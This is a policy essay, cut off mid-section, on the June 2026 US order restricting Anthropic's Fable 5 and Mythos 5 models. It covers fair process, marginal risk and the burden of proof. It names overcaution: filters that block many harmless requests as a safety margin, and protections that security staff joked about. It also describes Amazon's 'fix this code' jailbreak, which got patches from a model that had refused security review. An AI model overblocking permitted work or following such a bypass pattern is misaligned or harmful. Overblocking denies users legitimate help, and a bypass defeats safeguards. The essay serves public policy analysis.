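# Fair process for government restrictions on AI models: evidence, public rules, enforcement and time to fix

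## The US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the process its critics asked for

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let a limited group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and dropped the order on 30 June. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe the order as the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day.

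The order was a restrictive decision, meaning an act by which a government blocks, delays or limits access to an AI model. Such a decision can be a binding order or a request that a developer cannot safely refuse, and there was one of each in June 2026. People argued afterwards about whether Fable 5 was dangerous, but security experts, members of Congress and the two companies affected also objected to how the government had acted, and some of them described what a proper procedure would look like.

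A model such as Claude is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and can write and run code. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anthropic's customers receive the model's answers over the internet but never the weights. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers and governments study models through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In computer security, helpful and harmful requests are hard to tell apart because the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has ordinary civilian uses as well as harmful or military ones. For example, an engineer looks for flaws in a program to repair them, and an intruder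 looks for the same flaws to break in.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had itself given the government reason to worry. In April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in heavily scrutinised software and combine them into complete attacks, and declared it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic first gave access to twelve US technology and financial firms, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could patch their own systems before attackers found the flaws. The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

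Relations between Anthropic and the government were bad for other reasons too. The Defense Department had wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never applied to a US business. Anthropic went to court over the designation. The two sides then disagreed about who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan summarise Washington Post reporting that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company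 had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, some officials already wanted an order before the jailbreak prompted one.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for the public. When Fable 5's filters detected a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said that its own staff, the US government, private testers and the UK AI Security Institute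 (UK AISI, the British government body that tests AI models) had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic had also informed the government of the launch date several times, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, wrote it up and notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's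 frontier models. Axios reported that at least five more companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Administration officials and a source at Anthropic gave different accounts of how long the two sides had talked on Friday 12 June and how much the officials explained. One official said that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Another, quoted by Politico and later by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out.

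The order, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, was an export control, a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad or on giving foreign nationals access to them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that the company now needed an individual licence before it could make either model available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and gave no basis for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence, without issuing a general rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is uncertain whether the law allows such a letter to cover online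 access to a model. In an 18 June letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the department to name its legal authority.

Americans lost access under an order aimed at foreigners because US export law also covers foreign nationals inside the country. Giving them controlled technology on US soil is a "deemed export", which counts as shipping it to their home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Texas as much as a customer in Paris, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The only sure way to comply was to cut off everyone, which Anthropic did by about 10 pm.

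### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, complained that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. The company had seen a written report that it took to be the basis of the order. It called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it gets one particular kind of behaviour out of a model, and said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which would open up a wide range of behaviours. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model proof against every jailbreak, so a government that recalled models over narrow ones would halt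 new releases across the industry.

Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June, saying that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws that Fable 5 found according to Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models on this, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

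Sacks put the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports at length. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got through the barrier between the consumer product and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the hole or withdraw the model. According to the post, Amodei refused, and the government then acted "reluctantly", intending to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic had patched the problem. Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could be anything but serious, and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Sacks also denied any link with the earlier quarrels. Sacks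 presented this account as a belief formed after conversations with people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. A source familiar with the government's thinking similarly told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

The public evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic showed it to her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved, said that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's comparison with other models shows that Fable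 5 did nothing special in the cases Amazon wrote up. It does not rule out that someone could have got more out of the same bypass, and Sacks's charge was about what the bypass might make possible. The officials who made that charge published no test results to support it, and Amazon would not discuss what it had told them.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about Fable, according to Tom's Hardware. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that it could first make sure the government's own security apparatus was ready, and that rival models fell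 below that level. These three reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak or vet customers more strictly to prevent Chinese access, but neither step would do much if the concern was that the model was too capable for now. The letter gave no reason, so Anthropic had to guess which concern it needed to address.

### The models return, and OpenAI gets a request

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. The talks had stalled by Tuesday but continued, and on 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. The company could now give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies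 and government agencies. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these trusted partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes passages in which he also reserved the right to change the licence terms if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

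The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for a few days Mythos 5 was back in use, despite having fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 was not. This is less odd given that Mythos 5 went only to users the government had approved, while Fable 5 was meant for anyone.

On the same day OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and released it only to roughly 20 partners, whose names it had shared with the government but did not make public. No order compelled this. OpenAI had shown officials the model before the launch and held back the wider release "at their request", it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). In OpenAI's own evaluations, the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and it stayed below the level the company's safety policy defines as critical. OpenAI still agreed to the request, but objected that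 such a process should not become "the long-term default". An executive order of 2 June had set up government vetting before release and described it as voluntary. Two weeks after the Anthropic shutdown, it is hard to believe that OpenAI felt free to decline. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the Anthropic affair had told Axios. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was choosing company by company who got the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." The public got GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release, according to Quartz (2026).

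The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after the company trained a new filter against the behaviour in Amazon's report, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. A department spokesman, Benno Kass, had already praised the speed of the work when Mythos 5 came back. Two or three weeks is quick for a licensing dispute, but it was long enough to do damage abroad. The European Union had won an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) judges the whole approach volatile and ad hoc.

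### What the open letter asked for

Two days into the shutdown, on Sunday 14 June, a group of security experts published an open letter titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". SC Media reported that they addressed it to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Stamos, by then chief product officer at the AI security company Corridor, organised it. The letter had over 40 signatures by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The first signatories included Moussouris; Joe Levy, chief executive of the security firm Sophos; the computer scientist Paul Vixie; Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the software-testing company Veracode; Rachel Tobac of SocialProof Security; and Aaron Grattafiori, a security researcher at Nvidia. The letter stayed open for signing, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on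 Mythos* reported more than 120 signatures. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June.

The signatories wanted the order withdrawn, chiefly because they thought it took a good tool from defenders and little from attackers. They also looked past the case in hand. For future assessments of risk they asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process", and they were fairly specific about what it should contain:

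- evaluations that the government develops jointly with industry and academia
- rules that it makes in public
- transparent enforcement of those rules
- time for developers to remediate, that is, to repair a reported problem
- no more restriction than the risk requires

The June order does badly against this list, though worse on some points than others. Government testers had at least examined Fable's safeguards before the launch. But the order grew out of a single company's report, and there was no agreed scale for rating it. Anthropic conceded on 30 June that developers had no common standard for the severity of a jailbreak and that governments had none for when to act. The nearest thing to a rule was an unnamed official's remark to a reporter about models at the level of Mythos. The public learned the wording of the letter to Anthropic because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Anthropic says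 it had 90 minutes to fix the fault, while the government says it had some hours. As for restraint, the order was about foreign nationals but cut off every user in the United States. It also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners had, although the reported jailbreak was of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials who feared Chinese access to Mythos would have had a reason to include it, but Lutnick did not give that reason.

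The demand for time to fix a model is the one a government could most plausibly resist. Officials can write rules, agree on tests and decide how to publish their decisions long before any emergency. But if a jailbreak gave hundreds of millions of people a dangerous ability, officials could hardly leave the model available for a month while its developer fixed it. In his account, Sacks assumes that this was such a case, while the signatories thought it clearly was not.

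The signatories have their own interests. Many run or work for companies that find and fix software flaws, and they want the best tools for that work. Stamos told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, but 150 signatures cannot establish a claim that broad. The administration answered some of the criticism by attacking a critic. Axios reported that it was casting an outside researcher whom Anthropic had brought in to assess Amazon's findings as a "radical Democrat". But the procedural demands do not depend on who was right about Fable 5, and even a government with a sound case against a model could accept nearly all of them.

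### Anthropic's own test

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order met none of these principles.

Anthropic's request overlaps with the open letter on openness and technical evidence, but differs on how the rules should be made. Anthropic asks for a statute, so Congress would have to define the power and its limits. The letter's demand for public rule-making is easier to meet, because an agency can make rules in public under existing laws. The letter is also more specific about procedure. It names the people who should help write the tests and asks for time to fix problems, whereas Anthropic's words "fair" and "clear" could cover a right to fix problems, a right to see the evidence, or neither. Anthropic became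 a little more concrete on 30 June, when it asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". It had reason to want equal treatment, since officials had singled out its models while Jassy was telling Bessent that every developer's models were a concern.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that the company promoted fear of AI to get rules that would suit it. The accusation is relevant to the letter's first demand, because developers who help write the evaluations may write them to their own advantage, but it does not show that the proposed test is a bad one.

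Anthropic's wording also has a limit, because a statutory process for blocking unsafe deployments governs only orders. Officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol without issuing an order, and OpenAI agreed. Congress could pass a statute of that kind without affecting such requests.

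## What must be shown before a model is restricted, and by whom

Officials who order a developer to withdraw a model, or merely ask it to, believe that people will be safer without the model. That belief rests on at least six claims:

- The model can do something dangerous.
- Its safeguards do not reliably prevent this.
- Likely attackers would use the model.
- They could not do as well with something else.
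- The restriction would stop them.
- The harm avoided is greater than the cost of the restriction.

Evidence for one of these is rarely evidence for another. In June 2026, administration officials talked mainly about dangerous capabilities and broken safeguards, while their critics talked mainly about substitutes and costs. Each side could have been right about its own points without settling whether the order was justified.

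The jailbreak shows how far apart the claims can be. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes it from a blog post by Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 software with known flaws. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but wrote patches when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the patches. An attacker could abuse this by submitting someone else's program and looking at what the model changed. But the jailbreak did not unlock Mythos's ability to chain flaws into a whole attack without human help.

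Moussouris denied that this was a bypass, and called fixing bugs "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". Anthropic said that the jailbreak had got past part of Fable 5's safeguards without reaching dangerous behaviour. It had set the model's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it said that the jailbreak had got only into this margin. Anthropic's warning that recalls over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases has some support. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time.

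The administration had a reasonable reply. "Fable is Mythos with guardrails", Sacks wrote in a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), so a failure of the guardrails exposes Mythos. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi agreed that such a failure matters even if it does little harm, but thought the argument wrong in this case and proposed an experiment to settle it. The experiment would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that weaker models could not. Someone who does not know where the flaw is would attack the software using Fable 5 and the "fix this code" trick, and others would try with the weaker models. If the people using Fable 5 did better, that would show that the trick exposed Mythos's abilities. This is a stronger test than Anthropic's own comparison, which covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

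### Marginal risk

That experiment would measure marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. A capability is something the model can do, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, and it is a hazard if it could cause harm. Officials can't tell from either how much safer the world would be without the model. Anthropic found that eight other models could produce the same exploit as Fable 5, so the marginal risk from that one demonstration was close to zero, even though the capability was real.

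*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so nobody can recall them. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, the risk that exists without the model, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, the difficulty of defending against that added risk, and the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to the research available at the time, they found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

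Risk also depends on things outside the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, separates four factors: what the model enables, who might misuse it, where people deploy it, and how resilient society is. The same model is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals take months to install security updates than in one whose hospitals take days.

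Anthropic has proposed including marginal risk in a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the scale's four criteria is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models. The others are how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find the technique. "Fix this code" would score high for ease of discovery after newspapers printed it, but very low for capability gained. The weight given to each criterion will matter a good deal, and Anthropic has not yet said what it will be.

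### The open letter's argument

The signatories of the 14 June open letter based their case on marginal risk. They said that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", that defenders depend on them, and that adversaries are close behind. They concluded that the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

The "not uniquely good" claim is half right. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI the day before the order, distinguishes between finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit-building. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. UK AISI found a similar lead in simulated attacks on computer networks. Its *How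 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed one simulation in six of ten attempts and a harder one in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the easier one three times and did not complete the harder one. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model.

Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits to search for them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. So the signatories were wrong about Mythos with few safeguards, but probably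 right about what Amazon got Fable 5 to do, which was mostly to find flaws.

There is good evidence that defenders benefit from frontier models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that they did a year of penetration testing in under three weeks, and Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers. But both companies were Glasswing partners using a model that was not open to the public. The signatories themselves wrote that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security people joked about them on launch day. Defenders therefore probably lost more from the shutdown of Mythos 5 than from the shutdown of Fable 5.

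The signatories' interests also matter most here, because much of the evidence that defenders need these models comes from the signatories' own experience. They have less influence over the evidence on substitutes, since government institutes have tested rival models themselves.

The signatories also need to explain why switching models is harder for defenders than for attackers. If other models are nearly as good, both groups can switch to them, and the order does defenders little harm. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, offered an explanation when he told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." A bank, for example, may forbid its staff to use a Chinese model. This is plausible, but it is a claim about company rules, which nobody can check by testing models.

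On whether adversaries are close behind, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, compared with mostly 6 to 10 months in 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well on AISI's short tasks as a Claude model released four months earlier, at less than half the cost per task.

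The lag is larger for the most dangerous skills. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that in 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models achieved it in 20 of those tasks on average, with their safeguards switched off for the test. Kimi K3 did complete one of ten simulated network attacks, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

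UK AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get something similar. If so, a gap of some months is a reason to give defenders those models quickly and to keep them from everyone else. That argues against the complete shutdown of 12 June, but it does not support unrestricted access. It fits best with something like the Commerce Department's decision of 26 June, which let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again.

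Later events give some support to the signatories' conclusion. In September an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise". The attackers were combining hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to models without permission. The NCSC said the flaws they exploited were not new. Attackers of this kind had substitutes for Fable 5, so taking it away would have done little to stop them, though the trade in illegal access suggests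 that some of them could not get everything they wanted from open models.

### Who gains more from wide access

The same disagreement came up again in July 2026 over open-weight models, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese ones. On 24 July, twenty-five companies and other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed Nvidia's letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, that many independent teams will find and fix more problems than a few companies can, and that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

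Amodei answered within days in a post published by Anthropic. He denied ever having sought a ban on open-weight models and agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more. His main example was biology. He feared that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted rigorous testing before release to answer such questions for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

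Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones.

Amodei's point about biology is strong, because the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how fast a defence can reach the people who need it. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, even if many owners are slow to install it, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. Evidence about hacking should therefore not decide a case about pathogens, or the reverse. His remedy, testing models before release, covers only part of the problem. A test can show whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but to judge whether attackers or defenders gain more, a government would also need to know how long hospitals take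 to install updates and how quickly factories can make vaccines, which the test cannot show.

### When others can do it too

If a government cannot restrict a model when others are about as dangerous, the developer of each later model can use the same argument from substitutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows every model that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by less than 0.2 percentage points. Twenty models that each add 0.1 points would all pass, and together they would add 2 points. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes that companies or regulators decide how much total risk is tolerable before comparing models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly calls judging each open-weight release against the last a slippery slope.

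Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, referred in their safety policies to risk relative to rivals' models. In some cases, a company could weaken its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

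Williams and colleagues also list conditions under which one more risky model would add nothing to the danger of misuse. Attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths. The same conditions apply when a developer tells a government that restricting its model would be pointless. Showing that another model passes the same test is not enough, because attackers may not know about that model or may find it too hard to run.

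How much risk a new model appears to add depends on the baseline, the situation an analyst compares it with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI, such as one with the technology of 2023, and a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says fixed historical baselines are consistent but could hold a careful developer back while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

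Each baseline suits a different decision. An order against one company's model can only remove the risk which that model adds, so officials should compare the model with the alternatives attackers already have. A rule for all developers can change those alternatives, so the older baseline makes sense there. Officials who think that every model as capable as Mythos is too dangerous have an argument for a general rule with a fixed limit. AI has no agreed limit of this kind, but other industries do. In Britain's nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

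### Weighing the harm against the cost

A simple rule connects these claims. Restrict a model when the fall in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the cost of restricting:

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of the harm without the restriction, *q* is the probability with it, *L* is the loss if the harm happens, and *C* is the cost of the restriction to everyone it affects, including customers who had no part in the problem. In an invented example, suppose an attack would cost $50 billion and a restriction would lower its probability from 2.0% to 1.8%. That reduces the expected loss by 0.2% of $50 billion, or $100 million, so the restriction is worth imposing if it costs less than $100 million.

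The answer can reverse if attackers have substitutes for the model. Suppose now that the restriction costs $300 million and would cut the probability from 2.0% to 1.0% if attackers had nothing else to use. The benefit shrinks in proportion to the share of attackers who could do just as well with another tool.

| Attackers with an equally good substitute | Probability of attack under the restriction | Value of the harm avoided | Restrict at a cost of $300 million? |
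|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | $500 million | Yes |
| 40% | 1.4% | $300 million | Break-even |
| 80% | 1.8% | $100 million | No |
| 80%, and weaker defences add 0.3 points | 2.1% | minus $50 million | No |

The last row expresses the open letter's argument in numbers. If defenders lose a tool they need, the restriction can make an attack more likely, and it is then a mistake even if it has no other downside.

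The size of the loss matters just as much. For a pandemic that would cost $5 trillion, the same fall of 0.2 points is worth $10 billion, so a restriction could be justified even if most attackers had substitutes. A government can therefore reasonably be stricter about biology than about hacking.

Officials should also compare a ban with milder measures, not just with doing nothing. Anthropic says the filter it trained in June blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. If such a filter lowered the probability in the example from 2.0% to 1.85%, a complete ban that lowered it to 1.8% would reduce it by only another 0.05 percentage points. Officials would then have to show that this further reduction, worth $25 million, alone justified the ban's extra cost.

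Nobody can measure the probability of a cyberattack to within 0.2 points. Tests measure how often a model completes a task, and estimating the probability of disaster from that takes judgement. An official can still try high and low estimates and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the official knows which estimate needs more work. In the Fable 5 case, it was probably the estimate of the jailbreak's value to an attacker who already had GPT-5.5.

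### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. As of 12 June, neither side had published a test of what "fix this code" could do beyond the cases in Amazon's report. On that evidence, Fable 5 would stay online if the government had to show danger, and go offline if the developer had to show safety.

EFF, a US digital-rights group, is close to the view that the government must show danger. It wants AI policy to respond to real-world risk and to be no more burdensome than necessary, and it objected that officials had left models with similar hacking abilities uncontrolled. Epoch AI's figures on exploits show that EFF understated Mythos's technical lead, but its case does not depend on that point. EFF regards the Pentagon's earlier sanctions on Anthropic as retaliation for the company's refusal to drop its limits on military use. If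 officials can withdraw a product on suspicion alone, they can use security as a pretext for punishing a company they dislike, and outsiders will find it hard to tell. A developer also cannot prove that no jailbreak exists. When a government wrongly removes a useful tool, the harm is easy to overlook because nobody records the flaws that defenders would have found with it.

The July letter takes this view too far if "real and demonstrated harms" means that officials must wait for victims. Waiting would be absurd when the danger is a pandemic. A government can use a well-designed experiment to show that a model is dangerous, without waiting for an attack.

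Other dangerous industries often put the burden of proof on the developer, through a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Carmakers and healthcare providers use safety cases, and whoever writes one is supposed to keep it up to date for the life of the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI developers start writing a safety case when they plan a new training run, share it with governments, and commit to not deploying future models until the case passes an internal review.

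The argument for requiring a safety case from the developer is that the developer knows the model best, can test it most cheaply, and makes money from releasing it. If the government had to prove danger, a developer would have a reason not to look for it. With a safety case, ignorance counts against the developer. The government would also have specific claims to check in a crisis. If Anthropic had claimed in a safety case that no known jailbreak of Fable 5 gave attackers more than they could get from GPT-5.5, officials could have asked whether Amazon's report disproved that claim. The experiment with unpatched software would have been an obvious way to find out.

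However, a safety case needs a defined limit on acceptable risk. Without one, an official can still reject any case as unconvincing. Preparing a case also costs money, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Amodei would partly address the problem of cost by exempting less capable models, such as those of start-ups and universities, from mandatory testing.

The two views are easier to reconcile if the six claims are considered separately, because different parties hold the evidence for them. It is reasonable to require the developer of a highly capable model to show, before release, what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The government knows more about who the attackers are, and it chooses the remedy, so it should have to show that attackers would use the model, that the restriction would stop them and that a milder measure would not be enough. Both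 should provide evidence on substitutes. The developer can offer comparisons with other models, as Anthropic did, but government testers should repeat them because the developer has an incentive to find that its rivals' models are just as dangerous. Under this division, Anthropic would have had to produce its test results in June, and the Commerce Department would have had to explain why it needed to cut off Mythos 5 as well.

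## When a test result is good enough to support a restriction

A mistaken evaluation score that researchers could easily correct later does far more harm when a rule sets a threshold, meaning a test result that triggers consequences for a model. A developer whose model lands just over the threshold may have to withdraw it, and customers would lose a tool they were using, because of a difference that might have disappeared in a repeat test.

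The open letter described a sound assessment as "scientific". For an evaluation with legal consequences, this means that testers measure the danger they claim to measure, try hard enough to find it, and report how much chance could have affected the score. They also compare the model with a baseline, describe their method well enough for a second team to repeat it, and set the threshold before they run the test. The officials behind the June order published no evaluation of this kind.

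### Whether the test measures the danger

A test is valid if its score reflects what people want to know. For hacking, that is usually whether someone could use the model to break into a real organisation. Testers can't ethically try this, so they use substitutes. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two.

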